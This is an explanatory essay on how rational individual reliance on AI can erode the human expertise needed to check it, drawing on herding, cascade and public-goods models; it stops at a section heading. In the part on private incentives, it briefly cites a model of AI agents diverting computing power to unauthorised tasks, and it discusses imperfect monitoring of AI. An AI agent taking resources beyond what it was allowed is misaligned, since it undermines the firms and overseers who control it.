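# Rational reliance on AI and the loss of the human expertise needed to check it

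## What is the worry, and which economic ideas does it rest on?

People and organisations increasingly act on the answers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems without working them out for themselves. They are often right to do so, because the system is faster, cheaper and more accurate than they are. Economists and researchers in neighbouring fields have begun to ask whether many such choices, each sensible, can add up to a bad result. Somebody has to be able to tell when an AI system is wrong, and the people who can mostly learned how by doing the work that AI now does. A user who hands that work to AI saves time and money, but the harm from having fewer people able to check AI falls largely on others.

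*The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (Lovett, 2026) uses hiring to describe the problem. A firm that abolishes its entry-level jobs keeps all the savings on salaries and training, but every organisation that depends on the profession shares the loss of future experts.

In the economic argument, nobody makes a mistake, whereas the more familiar complaint is that people trust AI too much, an error that better information could correct. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) point out in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* that people who study less because they already have a good recommendation do not make themselves worse off at that moment. The harm comes later, from the loss of knowledge they would otherwise have passed on. Even a user who understood this would have little reason of their own to behave differently.

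Studies have measured a gap between what people can do with AI and what they can do without it. Lovett predicts from this gap and from the incentives of firms that whole professions will run short of expertise, and keeps that prediction separate from what studies have measured.

The argument also depends on AI being right most of the time, since relying on it would otherwise be careless. As of late 2026, more than a billion people use AI, and the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. These models still make mistakes, and the methods for monitoring them are imperfect.

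### The terms

Reliance, or deference, means acting on an AI's answer without forming or using a judgement of one's own. A doctor relies on an AI when she prescribes what it recommends without looking at the scan. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), a user can solve each task alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or use the AI and verify its answer. Only accepting the answer unchecked counts as reliance. In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), the philosopher Lange similarly distinguishes letting an AI's verdict replace one's own reasons from counting it as one reason among others.

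Independent expertise is the ability to judge whether an AI's answer is right without depending on that AI. For example, a radiologist has it if they can read a scan unaided instead of asking the system to double-check itself. Lovett distinguishes surface validation, such as catching nonsense or bad formatting, from substantive validation, which is recognising an answer that looks fine but is wrong. An experienced software engineer, for instance, may see that AI-written code that runs correctly today will be hard to maintain. Surface validation doesn't require deep knowledge of the field, so an organisation can employ many people to review AI output and still have very little independent expertise.

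A signal is a piece of evidence about the truth that is right more often than chance, such as a test that gives the correct result 70 times in 100. Precision measures how good an estimate is and equals the inverse of the variance of its errors, so a variance of one quarter means a precision of 4. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the precisions of what a person already knew, what the person learns by effort and what the AI recommends add up.

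In a made-up example, prior knowledge and a person's own study each have a precision of 1, and the AI's advice has a precision of 8. If errors follow a bell curve, then without AI the study raises the chance of landing within one unit of the truth from 68% to 84%. With AI, the same study takes just as much effort but raises that chance only from 99.7% to 99.8%.

An action may benefit people other than the person who takes it. Its private return is what that person gains, and its social return is what everyone gains, including that person. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of a software engineer who tracks down a rare bug. The engineer's private return is a working system. Publishing a clear account of the bug would help many later programmers but bring the engineer very little.

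The help to those later programmers is an information externality, a benefit or harm to others that a person does not take into account when learning or revealing something. Failing to reveal information can also be an externality. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews the theory of herding, in which people who copy their predecessors regardless of their own evidence leave later observers with nothing new to learn from.

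A public good is something that people can use without leaving less for others, and that they cannot stop others from using. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, if Bob pays for a streetlight, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from benefiting. A published warning that an AI system misreads a certain kind of scan fits this definition well. An expert's working hours do not, because an expert who spends a day at one hospital cannot spend it at another. The pool of experienced people for hire is closer to a commons, such as a fishery, which anyone may use but too many users can deplete. Lovett uses both terms, public good and commons, and both kinds of resource lead to free-riding, which means enjoying a benefit while leaving the burden of providing it to others.

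### Ten clinics, one AI

Suppose ten clinics use the same AI system to help with diagnosis. Any of them can keep an independent expert, at a cost of 10. The expert catches some of the AI's errors, which is worth 4 to that clinic, and warns the other nine, which is worth 1 to each. The total gain is 4 + 9 = 13, which is more than the cost, but the clinic that keeps the expert spends 10 and gains only 4.

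| | The other nine keep experts | The other nine keep none |
|---|---|---|
| This clinic keeps an expert | 4 + 9 − 10 = 3 | 4 − 10 = −6 |
| This clinic keeps none | 9 | 0 |

Each clinic is better off by 6 if it does without, whatever the others do. All ten therefore do without and end up with 0 each, when they could have had 3 each. The standard test for whether a public good is worth providing, which goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, compares its cost with the sum of its benefits to everyone. A clinic has no reason to apply that test, because it receives only its own share of the benefits.

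The result depends on the numbers. With seven clinics, the total gain would be exactly 10, so the group would lose nothing by failing to hire. A single owner of all ten clinics would keep the experts. So would one clinic large enough to gain more than 10 by itself, and the others would benefit without paying. The example also treats every expert's warnings as equally useful. If one expert's warnings made the next expert's redundant, the group would need only one expert, but still no clinic would choose to employ her.

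Nothing in the argument so far is specific to AI. Underinvestment in knowledge is an old subject in economics, and Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) is a classic source. AI changes the private return. Suppose that before AI the same expert also did the daily diagnostic work and was worth 12 to her clinic. Every clinic would then have hired an expert for its own needs, and the warnings would have come at no extra cost. When AI takes over work worth 8, the private return drops to 4 and the clinic no longer employs her, although she is still worth 13 to the group. Lovett uses the term "accidental alignment" for the earlier situation, in which firms trained experts because they needed junior staff to do junior work, not because they were considering the profession.

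Competition can make the loss of expertise worse. *Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) presents a preliminary model in which society's capacity to verify AI depends on people's total unaided ability, which no individual has enough reason to maintain. In the model, employers and customers also expect more output as average AI use rises, so anyone who uses less AI to keep in practice falls behind.

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, expresses the gap in a general form. Let *a* be the intensity of AI use, *B*(*a*) its net benefit now, and *H* the future value of the human capability that remains. The user maximises *B*(*a*) + *β*ₚ*H*, while society would maximise *B*(*a*) + *β*ₛ*H*, with *β*ₚ smaller than *β*ₛ. If AI displaces the practice that maintains capability, the user chooses more AI than is best for society, although some AI use is good on both counts.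 The smaller private weight is an assumption, so the result gives the direction of the gap but not its size.

The AI industry has a version of the clinics' problem with its benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI systems can do. Benchmarks need scarce experts to write and audit the questions. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proves that private producers will invest less in a benchmark's validity than is best for society if they cannot charge for all of its benefits.

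### Three things that can be lost

Existing experts can lose skill through lack of practice, which researchers call deskilling. A doctor who has worked with AI for some time may do worse when the system is down. This can happen well within a career, and because the doctor is still working, practice may restore some of the skill.

The supply of new experts can shrink even while existing experts keep their skills. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) calls this the "missing junior loop". People learn to judge work by first doing a lot of it, and AI now does the routine work on which beginners trained. The loss takes years to appear because firms that hire experienced staff today rely on training that other firms paid for 5 to 20 years ago. Lovett estimates that if firms began to cut entry-level jobs in 2023, the shortage of experienced people would appear between 2030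 and 2045.

The shared stock of knowledge can shrink too. Economists who model this distinguish general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. People usually gain both when they study a problem, according to the MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), and the general knowledge they gain adds to the shared stock. That stock needs constant renewal because new diseases appear and treatments change. If people get the context-specific answer from AI and skip the study, they add less general knowledge to the stock.

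One of these losses can occur without the others. A hospital may have excellent senior doctors and no trainees, or skilled staff who settle every hard case privately with an AI and publish nothing. A study in which doctors do worse without AI is therefore evidence of deskilling, but it does not show whether the profession is training enough successors.

The word "verifiable" also causes some confusion because it has two senses in this debate. Verifiable expertise may mean expertise that can verify AI, or expertise that other people can recognise. Catalini and colleagues are concerned with both. They regard human capacity to verify AI output as the scarce resource, and they want employers to be able to see experts' records of past decisions.

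A person without expertise can look competent by copying the AI's answers, as long as the AI is right. If half the applicants at the ten clinics were such imitators, and nobody could identify them, the expected total gain from a hire would fall from 13 to 6.5. Because that is less than the cost of 10, even a buyer acting for all ten clinics would decline to hire.

### When the worry would be unfounded

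Reliance does this kind of harm only if several conditions hold together. Any one of the following would be enough to prevent it in a given field, and whether any of them holds may well differ between, say, radiology and law.

1. AI needs no checking. Lovett's argument assumes that AI goes on needing human oversight wherever mistakes are costly. The bar is lower than perfection. The clinics' expert is worth 13 and costs 10, so an AI good enough to remove a quarter of her value would make it right, for everyone, to let her go.

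2. Machines can do the checking. Suppose an AI is wrong once in 100 answers and a second system misses one error in ten. If the misses are unrelated to what makes an error hard to avoid, only one answer in 1,000 is wrong and gets through. If the second system has exactly the blind spots of the first, every error gets through, now with a second opinion in its favour. Catalini and colleagues expect shared blind spots to produce false confidence. How far the errors of different systems really coincide is a matter for measurement.

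3. Private incentives suffice. A clinic that had to pay for the harm its AI did might find that an expert was worth 10 or more to it alone. In the model of Catalini and colleagues, firms spend more on verification as their liability rises, and close to the minimum when they have none. People also sometimes provide public goods without compulsion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* treats as a fact in need of explanation, so a free-rider problem on paper does not prove a shortage in practice. More checking is not always better, either. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms that pay to stop their AI agents from diverting computing power to unauthorised tasks. When all firms spend more on this, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which undoes part of the benefit, so people need not end up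 better off. A small coordinated shift of money from AI capacity to verification can still help them. Pinter's verification is control over AI agents, however, and the model does not include a stock of human expertise that could run down.

4. AI use builds as much expertise as it displaces. Battu's result reverses when AI leads people to explore more, as a system might if it asked users for their own diagnosis before it revealed an answer. People may also spend the time they save on harder problems, and add to shared knowledge that way. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, regard this as the crucial test of the model of Acemoglu and colleagues. If people systematically redirected their effort into work that others can learn from, they argue, its central mechanism would fail outright.

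## Why would a sensible person set aside their own judgement and follow the AI?

Someone with good evidence of their own can still be right to ignore it if another person's choice points to stronger evidence. Economists built a theory of herding on this observation in 1992. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) illustrates it with 100 diners choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Before anyone has any evidence, A has a 51% chance of being better. Each diner then receives a private signal of the same quality. Ninety-nine signals favour B, but the one diner whose signal favours A chooses first.

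The first diner goes to A. The second diner infers from this choice that the first diner's signal favoured A. That signal cancels her own signal for B, so she also goes to A because of its small initial advantage. She would have gone there with either signal, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision that she did. All 100 diners end up at A, although their combined signals make it practically certain that B is better.

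If the second diner had followed her own signal, the third and everyone after would have chosen B. Banerjee calls the harm she does to them by ignoring her signal a "herd externality".

### How a crowd stops learning

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) calculated how often such crowds go wrong. In their basic model, people decide in turn whether to adopt something, such as a new medical procedure, that is equally likely to be good or bad. Everyone sees what earlier people did, but not the private signals behind those choices. Suppose each signal is right two times in three, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

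The first person follows her own signal. The second person infers that signal from her choice. If his own signal agrees with hers, he makes the same choice, and if it disagrees, he tosses a coin. There are therefore four possible outcomes.

| First two signals | Chance | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 4/9 | A right cascade |
| Right, then wrong | 2/9 | A right cascade half the time, otherwise none yet |
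| Wrong, then right | 2/9 | A wrong cascade half the time, otherwise none yet |
| Both wrong | 1/9 | A wrong cascade |

After two people, a right cascade has formed with probability 5/9, a wrong one with probability 2/9, and none with probability 2/9.

Two matching choices are enough because they outweigh the next person's own signal. Suppose two people have adopted the procedure and a third receives an unfavourable signal. Two adoptions are 2.5 times as likely if the procedure is good as if it is bad (5/9 against 2/9), while her unfavourable signal is only twice as likely if it is bad. She therefore adopts, with a 5/9 chance of being right. She would also have adopted after a favourable signal, so the fourth person learns nothing from her choice and copies too, as does everyone who follows.

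If the first two choices differ, they cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first. The chance that no cascade has started after ten people is about 1 in 1,800. Five right cascades start for every two wrong ones, so the crowd ends up right about 71% of the time, compared with 67% for a person who saw nobody else's choice. Once a cascade has started, adding more people to the queue doesn't improve the crowd's accuracy, because their choices don't reveal their signals.

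If people could see each other's signals instead, a majority vote among eleven of them would be right 88% of the time, and a large crowd would almost never be wrong. In their 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a crowd in this model gets less than half of the possible gain from pooling its information, however good the signals are. When signals are right two times in three, the crowd gets one seventh of that gain.

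### What can break a herd

A herd of any size may rest on the choices of two people, which makes it fragile. In the 1992 model, a public signal slightly less informative than one person's private signal can make people use their own evidence again. When private signals are right 75% of the time, the thousandth person has an 81% chance of being in a correct cascade without public signals. Bikhchandani and colleagues put that chance at 86% with an average of one public signal per thousand people, and at 98% with ten.

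Very strong private evidence can break a herd too. In a 1996 draft of *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (2000), Smith and Sørensen state that wrong herds can arise among rational people if and only if the strength of private signals is limited. When every signal is right two times in three, nobody ever has enough evidence to defy the crowd. If there is no limit, somebody sooner or later gets nearly conclusive evidence, like a doctor who sees an unmistakable fracture that her colleagues have been calling a sprain. She acts on it, and the others learn a great deal from her dissent.

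That may take a very long time. Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026), in *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, study crowds that are certain to settle on the right choice eventually. The average number of people who choose wrongly first can still be infinite, because strong signals are too rare. They find that, for a broad class of signals, a planner could not speed this up by deciding how much of the past to show each person. People who get precise information about earlier choices rely on it, so their own choices reveal little, while people who get vague information reveal more but make more mistakes.

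Paying people to go against the herd works in their model. The planner must be ready to offer substantial sums to an unlimited number of people, but the amount actually paid can be as small as the planner likes.

Cascades also need coarse choices. A diner can only pick A or B, so later diners can't tell whether she was nearly indifferent. If people can make finely graded choices and have reason to do so, as when each states a probability, even a weak signal shifts the answer a little, and later people can infer the signal from that shift. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues gives this as a standard case in which cascades do not occur.

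Imitation can make a herd more informative. In *Informative Imitation*, Antić and Pei (2026) assume that each person sees only the last few choices and that some people know the truth. Suppose one person in five knows whether a product is good, and half of all people find it so cheap that they buy it regardless. If uninformed people in the other half never copy, two purchases in a row are 1.44 times as likely for a good product as for a bad one. If they always buy after seeing two purchases in a row, the ratio rises to 1.6. Copying lengthens runs, so the two purchases a newcomer sees are more likely to belong to a long run, and long runs contain more choices by informed people. The effect can reverse when people learn of the product only by seeing others buy it. It also depends on informed people continuing to arrive at the same rate.

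The experiment in *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) found another benefit. Participants who could already see everyone's signals did better when they could also see everyone's actions, although the actions contained no further information. Perhaps people who struggle to interpret raw evidence can still recognise a sensible response to it.

### An AI that everyone consults first

Now suppose an AI replaces the first mover. It is right 85% of the time, and each of eleven people is right 70% of the time unaided. Assume for now that each person's errors are independent of the others' and of the AI's. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two accuracies in a cascade model of AI labels that mark news stories as true or false for social media users.

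A given person and the AI will disagree in 360 of 1,000 cases. The AI will be right in 255 of these and the person in 105, so she should follow the AI even when her own evidence points the other way. Each of the other ten people has the same reason to follow the AI, so unlike the diners, they do not need to see one another's choices.

All eleven choices then repeat the AI's answer. An observer who mistook them for eleven independent opinions would put the odds that they are right at about 11,000 to 1, when the true odds are less than 6 to 1. How much the group loses depends on what this outcome is compared with.

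| What the group does | How often it is right |
|---|---|
| One person decides alone | 70% |
| People choose in turn, without AI, and copy each other | about 75% |
| Everyone follows the AI | 85% |
| A majority of eleven independent judgements decides | 92% |
| The group weighs the AI's answer together with all eleven judgements | 95% |

Following the AI is a clear improvement on an ordinary herd. It is worse than pooling what the eleven people know.

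In the model of Lu and colleagues, everyone should generally follow an AI that is at least as accurate as they are. If the AI is right 72% of the time, everyone would follow it and be right 72% of the time, but they would have been right 75% of the time by copying each other. An AI that is right only 60% of the time would not override anyone's own judgement at the start. It would still decide close cases, and by the model's formulas the crowd would end up right 78% of the time. A more accurate AI can therefore make a group less accurate, even though each person is right to follow it.

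People might instead be wary and treat the AI's answer as weaker evidence than their own judgement. If they choose one after another, a wary crowd overturns 62% of the AI's errors but also 11% of its right answers. When the AI is right 85% of the time, the wary crowd does about as well as the deferential one. If leaving an AI error in place is five times as bad as overturning a right answer, full deference is better only when the AI is right more than 96% of the time.

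A herd that follows a good AI is also harder to break up than the herds modelled in 1992. If the AI is right 85% of the time, people return to using their own evidence only after two contrary public reports, each as reliable as one person's judgement. If it is right 99% of the time, they do so only after five.

### Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's

Each of the eleven people has a judgement, and the group loses these judgements only because nobody reports them. They could write down their answers before the AI gives its own, and then follow the AI as before. Each person would still make the best choice on the evidence available at the time, and the group would also have a record of eleven independent judgements.

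The best use of that file is to reject the AI's answer whenever at least seven of the eleven disagree with it. In 1,000 cases, the AI makes 150 errors. This rule catches about 118 of them but also rejects about 18 of the AI's 850 right answers, so the group's errors fall from 150 to about 50.

Banerjee reached a similar conclusion for crowds without AI, and found that society can gain if the first people to decide cannot see what others have chosen. An older example comes from the Talmud, which says that the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior so that junior judges could not simply follow senior ones. Some courts still vote this way, including those of the US Navy.

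People can also report their own judgement after seeing the AI's answer, if they state a probability instead of a verdict. They should be 93% confident in the answer if their own judgement agrees with it, and 71% confident if it disagrees. They would act on the answer in either case, but their stated probability shows whether they agreed. This method depends on people not letting the AI's answer influence their own judgement, which is a good reason to ask them before they see it.

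Recorded judgements are less useful when people make the same mistakes. Eleven doctors who learned from the same textbook may all misread the same scan, so their majority would be right less than 92% of the time. Somebody must also collect the answers and act on them. Careful judgement takes effort, and a person who intends to follow the AI anyway has little personal reason to make that effort.

### How far people follow AI in experiments

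Lu and colleagues compared their model with data from an earlier experiment, in which 480 groups of eleven people judged in turn whether news stories were true. The AI was right 75% of the time. The participants' own first impressions were right about 51.5% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. A person who knew these figures would have followed the AI every time.

Most participants did not set aside their own judgement. When they saw the AI's verdict after forming a first impression, they gave it on average about half as much weight as that impression, and about as much as three or four earlier participants' judgements. That number rose to about six when the AI's verdict came first. Participants varied widely, though, and roughly 20% gave the AI at least as much weight as their own judgement, which is enough to start a cascade. The data come from a single experiment with 40 news stories,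 and the same people took part in several groups.

When people herd, those who trust themselves too much can help the group by revealing what they know. These participants knew too little for their stubbornness to help much. The majority vote of eleven people who are each right 51.5% of the time would be right about 54% of the time, far less often than the AI. Independent judgement is therefore worth protecting only where people have some expertise.

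Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied a wider range of choices. Each of the 1,500 participants made ten of 30 economic decisions, such as how to invest or how much to give away. They first said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI or decided without one. The AI tended to favour a participant's leaning, giving 63% more arguments for it than against it. Even so, the chats brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the opposite.

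The chats also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. This fits the theory's assumption that following AI advice benefits the individual. The experiment measured people one at a time, so it did not test whether a group learns less when its members' choices converge.

People do not seem to defer to AI just because it is AI. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) re-examines data from an earlier study by Vodrahalli and colleagues, in which participants changed their beliefs by similar amounts whether the advice was labelled as human or AI. In the 2026 paper's own experiment, even the participants most aligned with the AI did not simply copy its recommendations.

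AI agents that decide in turn can also herd. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models* (Jain and Krishnamurthy, 2025) proves this for agents that combine a language model with a program for updating beliefs. These agents form a cascade even if they share a limited number of their private observations. A chain of AI reviewers who see each other's verdicts may therefore provide less checking than the number of reviewers suggests.

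### Where real AI use differs from the models

In the 1992 models, nobody finds out how earlier choices turned out. Real users often do, and this can end a herd quickly. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe the spread of a hybrid seed corn among 84 growers in a New Mexico village. It yielded three times as much as the old variety, and the share of growers planting it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947. By 1949 the share had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse. Programmers get equally clear feedback when AI-written code crashes. The cascade model fits better where outcomes take years to appear, or never do, as when a bank follows an AI and rejects an applicant who would have repaid the loan.

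An AI's developer can also correct it, whereas the first diner chooses only once. A corrected version gives every user new public information at the same time. But developers need someone to tell them about the errors, and users who silently follow the AI do not report any.

Finally, users can ask an AI for its reasons. If a doctor learns that an AI's diagnosis rests on a blood test she knows is unreliable, she has good reason to overrule it, even if the AI is usually right. Conlon and Schwardmann found that choices converged more when the AI stated more objective facts, which suggests that participants learned from the content of the advice. But unless a user writes down what she learned and why she agreed or disagreed, later users still see only her choice.

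## If learning from AI is cheap, who still learns from the world?

The eleven people who followed an AI in the last section had all formed their own judgements, and a group could keep those judgements by having people write them down. But forming a judgement usually takes work. A doctor has to read the scan, and a lawyer has to look up the cases.

A person who would follow the AI whether or not she agreed with it has no reason of her own to make even a small effort to form an independent view. If someone asks for her view before she sees the AI's, she may only guess.

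The same thing happens in the basic cascade model. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if signals have any price, nobody after the first person buys one. A signal that contradicted the first person's choice would at most leave the second person undecided, so it is worth nothing to her. When signals are right two times in three, the crowd ends up right 67% of the time, compared with 71% when signals are free.

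### Why nobody pays for what everyone can copy

Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), found an extreme form of this problem in financial markets. In their model, the return on a share depends partly on a fact that traders can pay to discover. Traders who pay for the research buy when the news is good, which pushes the price up, and other traders can learn from the price.

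If the price revealed everything the researchers knew, traders could do just as well without paying for research, so each researcher would stop. But if they all stopped, the price would reveal nothing and a single trader could profit by starting again, so the market has no stable outcome.

It can have one if prices also move for unrelated reasons, so that other traders cannot be sure what a high price means. Researchers then keep enough of an advantage to cover their costs. As long as some traders do research and others do not, the price reveals this share of the variation in the fact:

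1 − (e^(2*ac*) − 1)/*n*

Here *c* is the cost of research, *a* measures how much traders dislike risk, and *n* is the ratio of the variation that research can explain to the variation that it cannot. If *n* is 1 and *ac* is 0.05, the price reveals 89% of the variation. If the cost doubles, it reveals 78%. More noise makes copying harder but also draws in more researchers, and these effects cancel exactly, so the amount of noise does not appear in the formula.

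Grossman and Stiglitz studied the incentive to do any research at all, not how much research would be best for society. An AI that immediately gave everyone whatever any user had discovered would weaken that incentive in the same way as a fully revealing price.

### How much people find out for themselves

People can also look into a question a little, instead of fully or not at all. *Social learning and costly information acquisition* (Burguet and Vives, 2000) models successive generations trying to predict an unknown quantity. They see a noisy average of earlier predictions and can buy evidence of their own, though greater precision costs more. If public knowledge has precision *τ* and a person buys precision *x* at cost *C*(*x*), her expected loss is 1/(*τ* + *x*) + *C*(*x*).

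The first small amount of evidence reduces her expected error at a rate of 1/*τ*². *Information and Learning in Markets* (Vives, 2009) shows that she buys no evidence once *τ* reaches 1/√*C*′(0), where *C*′(0) is the marginal cost of precision when she has bought none. If each unit of precision costs 0.01, she buys none once *τ* reaches 10.

Someone who starts with a precision of 1 and finds it worthwhile to reach 10 has to gather 9 more units herself. If an AI gives her 8 of those units, she gathers only 1. Her final precision is still 10, so the AI saves her effort without making her more accurate. It also cuts the new evidence she gathers by eight ninths, and an AI that supplied all 9 units would cut it to zero.

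Burguet and Vives find that people gather less evidence than is best for society because they ignore its value to later generations. If society cared about distant generations as much as the present one, it would want public knowledge to grow without limit. But when people decide for themselves how much evidence to gather, public knowledge stops growing at some limit whenever even the first bit of evidence takes effort or money to get.

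Starting with more public knowledge can even do harm. Suppose people see earlier predictions with noise of variance 0.1. By Vives's formulas, a generation that starts with a public precision of 1 relies heavily on its own evidence and leaves the next generation with a precision of 9.1. A generation that starts with 4 buys less evidence and leaves only 7.6. The better-informed generation saves 0.03 per person, but its successors must buy more evidence, and by the fourth generation their extra costs exceed that saving.

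Ali (2018), in *Herding with costly information*, states exactly when a crowd is sure to end up right. At any level of confidence short of certainty, there must be some chance that the next person will buy evidence that can overturn the prevailing view. For a yes-or-no choice, the evidence must be strong enough to reverse the choice, so a test that is right 90% of the time is worthless to someone with an AI that is right 95% of the time. For finely graded choices, weak evidence is enough, but some people must be able to get it at almost no cost.

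This condition is hard to meet when checking an answer requires training. A person who would need a year of study before she could judge an AI's work cannot gain part of that ability with just a little study.

A small charge for looking at other people's choices can help, according to Bikhchandani and colleagues. Someone with strong evidence may then decide not to look, so others can learn more from her choice. In the laboratory experiment *Social learning through endogenous information acquisition*, participants had private information and could pay to see earlier decisions. As the theory predicted, a small charge improved decisions, although those who paid to look often did worse because they conformed too much.

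### Waiting for someone else to experiment

Some knowledge comes only from trying things out. In *Strategic Experimentation*, Bolton and Harris (1999) study people who repeatedly choose between a familiar option and an uncertain one and can see the results of everyone's trials. Each person would like the others to do the experimenting. But a person may also experiment more now because good results would lead others to experiment later, and she would learn from them. Bolton and Harris call this the encouragement effect.

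*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) solves a simpler version, using the example of health authorities testing a new drug. Suppose the established drug is worth 1 per period, while the new one is worth an average of 2 per period if it works and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose also that a single success proves the new drug works, and that the authorities discount the future at the same rate as a working drug produces successes.

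By their formula, a single authority gives up on the drug when the chance that it works has fallen to 1/3. Ten cooperating authorities would continue until the chance was 1/12. If the ten act separately and all follow the same strategy, they stop at 1/3, as a single authority would. The encouragement effect is absent here because everyone learns all they need to know from the first success.

If the drug starts with a 50% chance of working, authorities acting separately will miss a good drug half the time, while cooperating authorities will miss it 9% of the time. Taking turns at experimenting brings them closer to the cooperative result. The model assumes that everyone sees everyone else's results. An AI that collected and shared those results would make this assumption more realistic and waiting for others to experiment more attractive.

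### Rogers' paradox

*Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers, 1988) found that a population that can copy need not do better than one that cannot, even when copying is easy and reasonably reliable. It describes an imaginary species, the snerdwump, whose environment changes now and then. Some snerdwumps work out the right behaviour for themselves, which takes effort. Others copy a random member of the previous generation.

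Unlike an individual learner's payoff, a copier's depends on what others do. While copiers are rare, they mostly copy learners, so they get recent information without having to learn it themselves. As copiers become common, they increasingly copy other copiers, and their information gets older. If everybody copied, nobody would notice changes in the environment.

The table uses Rogers' formula with a 1% chance of disruption per generation, a learning cost of 0.05 and no cost for copying. A payoff of 1 means always behaving correctly at no cost, and 0 is the payoff from guessing at random.

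| Share who copy | Copier's payoff | Learner's payoff | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.965 |
| 81% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 95% | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

Copying spreads as long as copiers do better than learners, so it stops at 81%. The average payoff is then 0.95, the same as if copying were impossible.

The population would be better off if only about half copied. But at that point any learner could raise her own payoff from 0.95 to 0.98 by switching to copying. Her switch would make others' information a little older, but she would ignore that harm. When half the population copies, the harm is worth about 0.02, which is less than her gain of 0.03. By the time 60% copy, the harm is larger than the gain, but copying continues to spread until it reaches 81%. The average payoff is then 0.015 lower than it was at 50%. The loss is small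 because learning reduces a learner's payoff only slightly.

The population also knows less than before. Everyone behaves correctly when everyone learns individually, but 98% do when 81% are copiers. The effort that copiers save exactly offsets the mistakes. Reducing the effort of individual learning would help. If it fell to 0.02, the share of copiers would fall to about half and the average payoff would rise to 0.98.

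### Adding an AI that mirrors the population

Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, add an AI to a simulation of this kind. The simulation has 1,000 agents, and the right behaviour has a 1% chance of changing at each step. Agents with the right behaviour are "adapted" and survive the step with probability 0.93, while the others survive with probability 0.85. New agents replace those who die and usually inherit a survivor's way of learning.

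Individual learning succeeds with probability 0.66, which the learning penalty of 0.05 reduces to 0.95 × 0.66 = 0.627. If all 1,000 agents learn for themselves, 627 find the right behaviour and about 583 of these survive, so the share of adapted agents settles at about 0.58.

If agents can also copy each other without penalty, whichever way of learning works better spreads. Individual learning and copying can therefore coexist in the long run only if they work equally well. Individual learners do as well as before because their success doesn't depend on anyone else, so copiers must match them, and the average stays at 0.58.

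Agents can consult the AI without penalty, and at the end of each step it is updated to match the population's average knowledge. If 58% of agents have the right behaviour, the AI supplies it 58% of the time. In the simulations, the share of adapted agents again settled at 58%. It stayed there when Collins and colleagues made the AI relatively more attractive by increasing the penalty for copying other people or making such copying less reliable.

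So this AI leaves the population no worse off than it would be without any copying, but its benefit disappears because fewer agents learn from the world. The simulation may be somewhat too favourable to AI, however, because it treats the disadvantage of learning from the world as a lower chance of success. If that learning instead took extra time or effort, as in Rogers' model, equal payoffs would mean that fewer agents had the right behaviour than before.

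### What the users, the developer and society can do

Collins and colleagues then tested several ways to improve the result. One was to make the AI unavailable whenever it was likely to do worse than individual learning, a restriction that could come from users themselves or from the designers and regulators who control their access. Agents relied on the AI much less, but the share of adapted agents did not change. The rule helps individuals avoid bad advice but does not make individual learning more successful.

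Agents did better when they consulted the AI first and learned for themselves if its answer failed. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007) proposed this strategy in *Critical Social Learning* as a solution to Rogers' paradox. If the AI is right 58% of the time, an agent who uses it this way succeeds 84% of the time, compared with 63% for one who only learns alone. The AI then learns from a better-informed population, so its answers improve too. The gain was smaller when the world changed very fast.

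The strategy assumes that agents can tell whether the AI's answer was right. A programmer can tell easily when the code crashes, but a doctor with an unusual scan needs independent expertise, which easy access to AI answers discourages people from acquiring. The same problem limits what society can achieve by giving people a right to overrule AI. Collins and colleagues mention Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, under which users must be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output, but that right is of little use to someone who cannot recognise a wrong answer.

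The developer can choose how often to update the AI. When agents checked its answers, very rare updates reduced the share of adapted agents, especially in a fast-changing world. Above a certain frequency, updating more often made almost no difference.

In a final variant, using the AI weakens people's own ability to learn. Each time an agent learns from the AI, its chance of learning successfully on its own falls by a tenth, so after seven uses it has fallen by more than half. Even with agents who check the AI's answers, the population ends up knowing less than it does without this effect.

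The damage was avoided or reversed in two cases. When agents could also copy other people, which took more resources than using the AI but didn't reduce their skill, they gradually moved away from the AI and the population's knowledge stayed high. Knowledge also recovered when the AI was later phased out. But new agents in this model start with their full ability, so skills return faster than they would in a profession where training a replacement takes ten years.

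### When the AI makes discoveries or helps people learn

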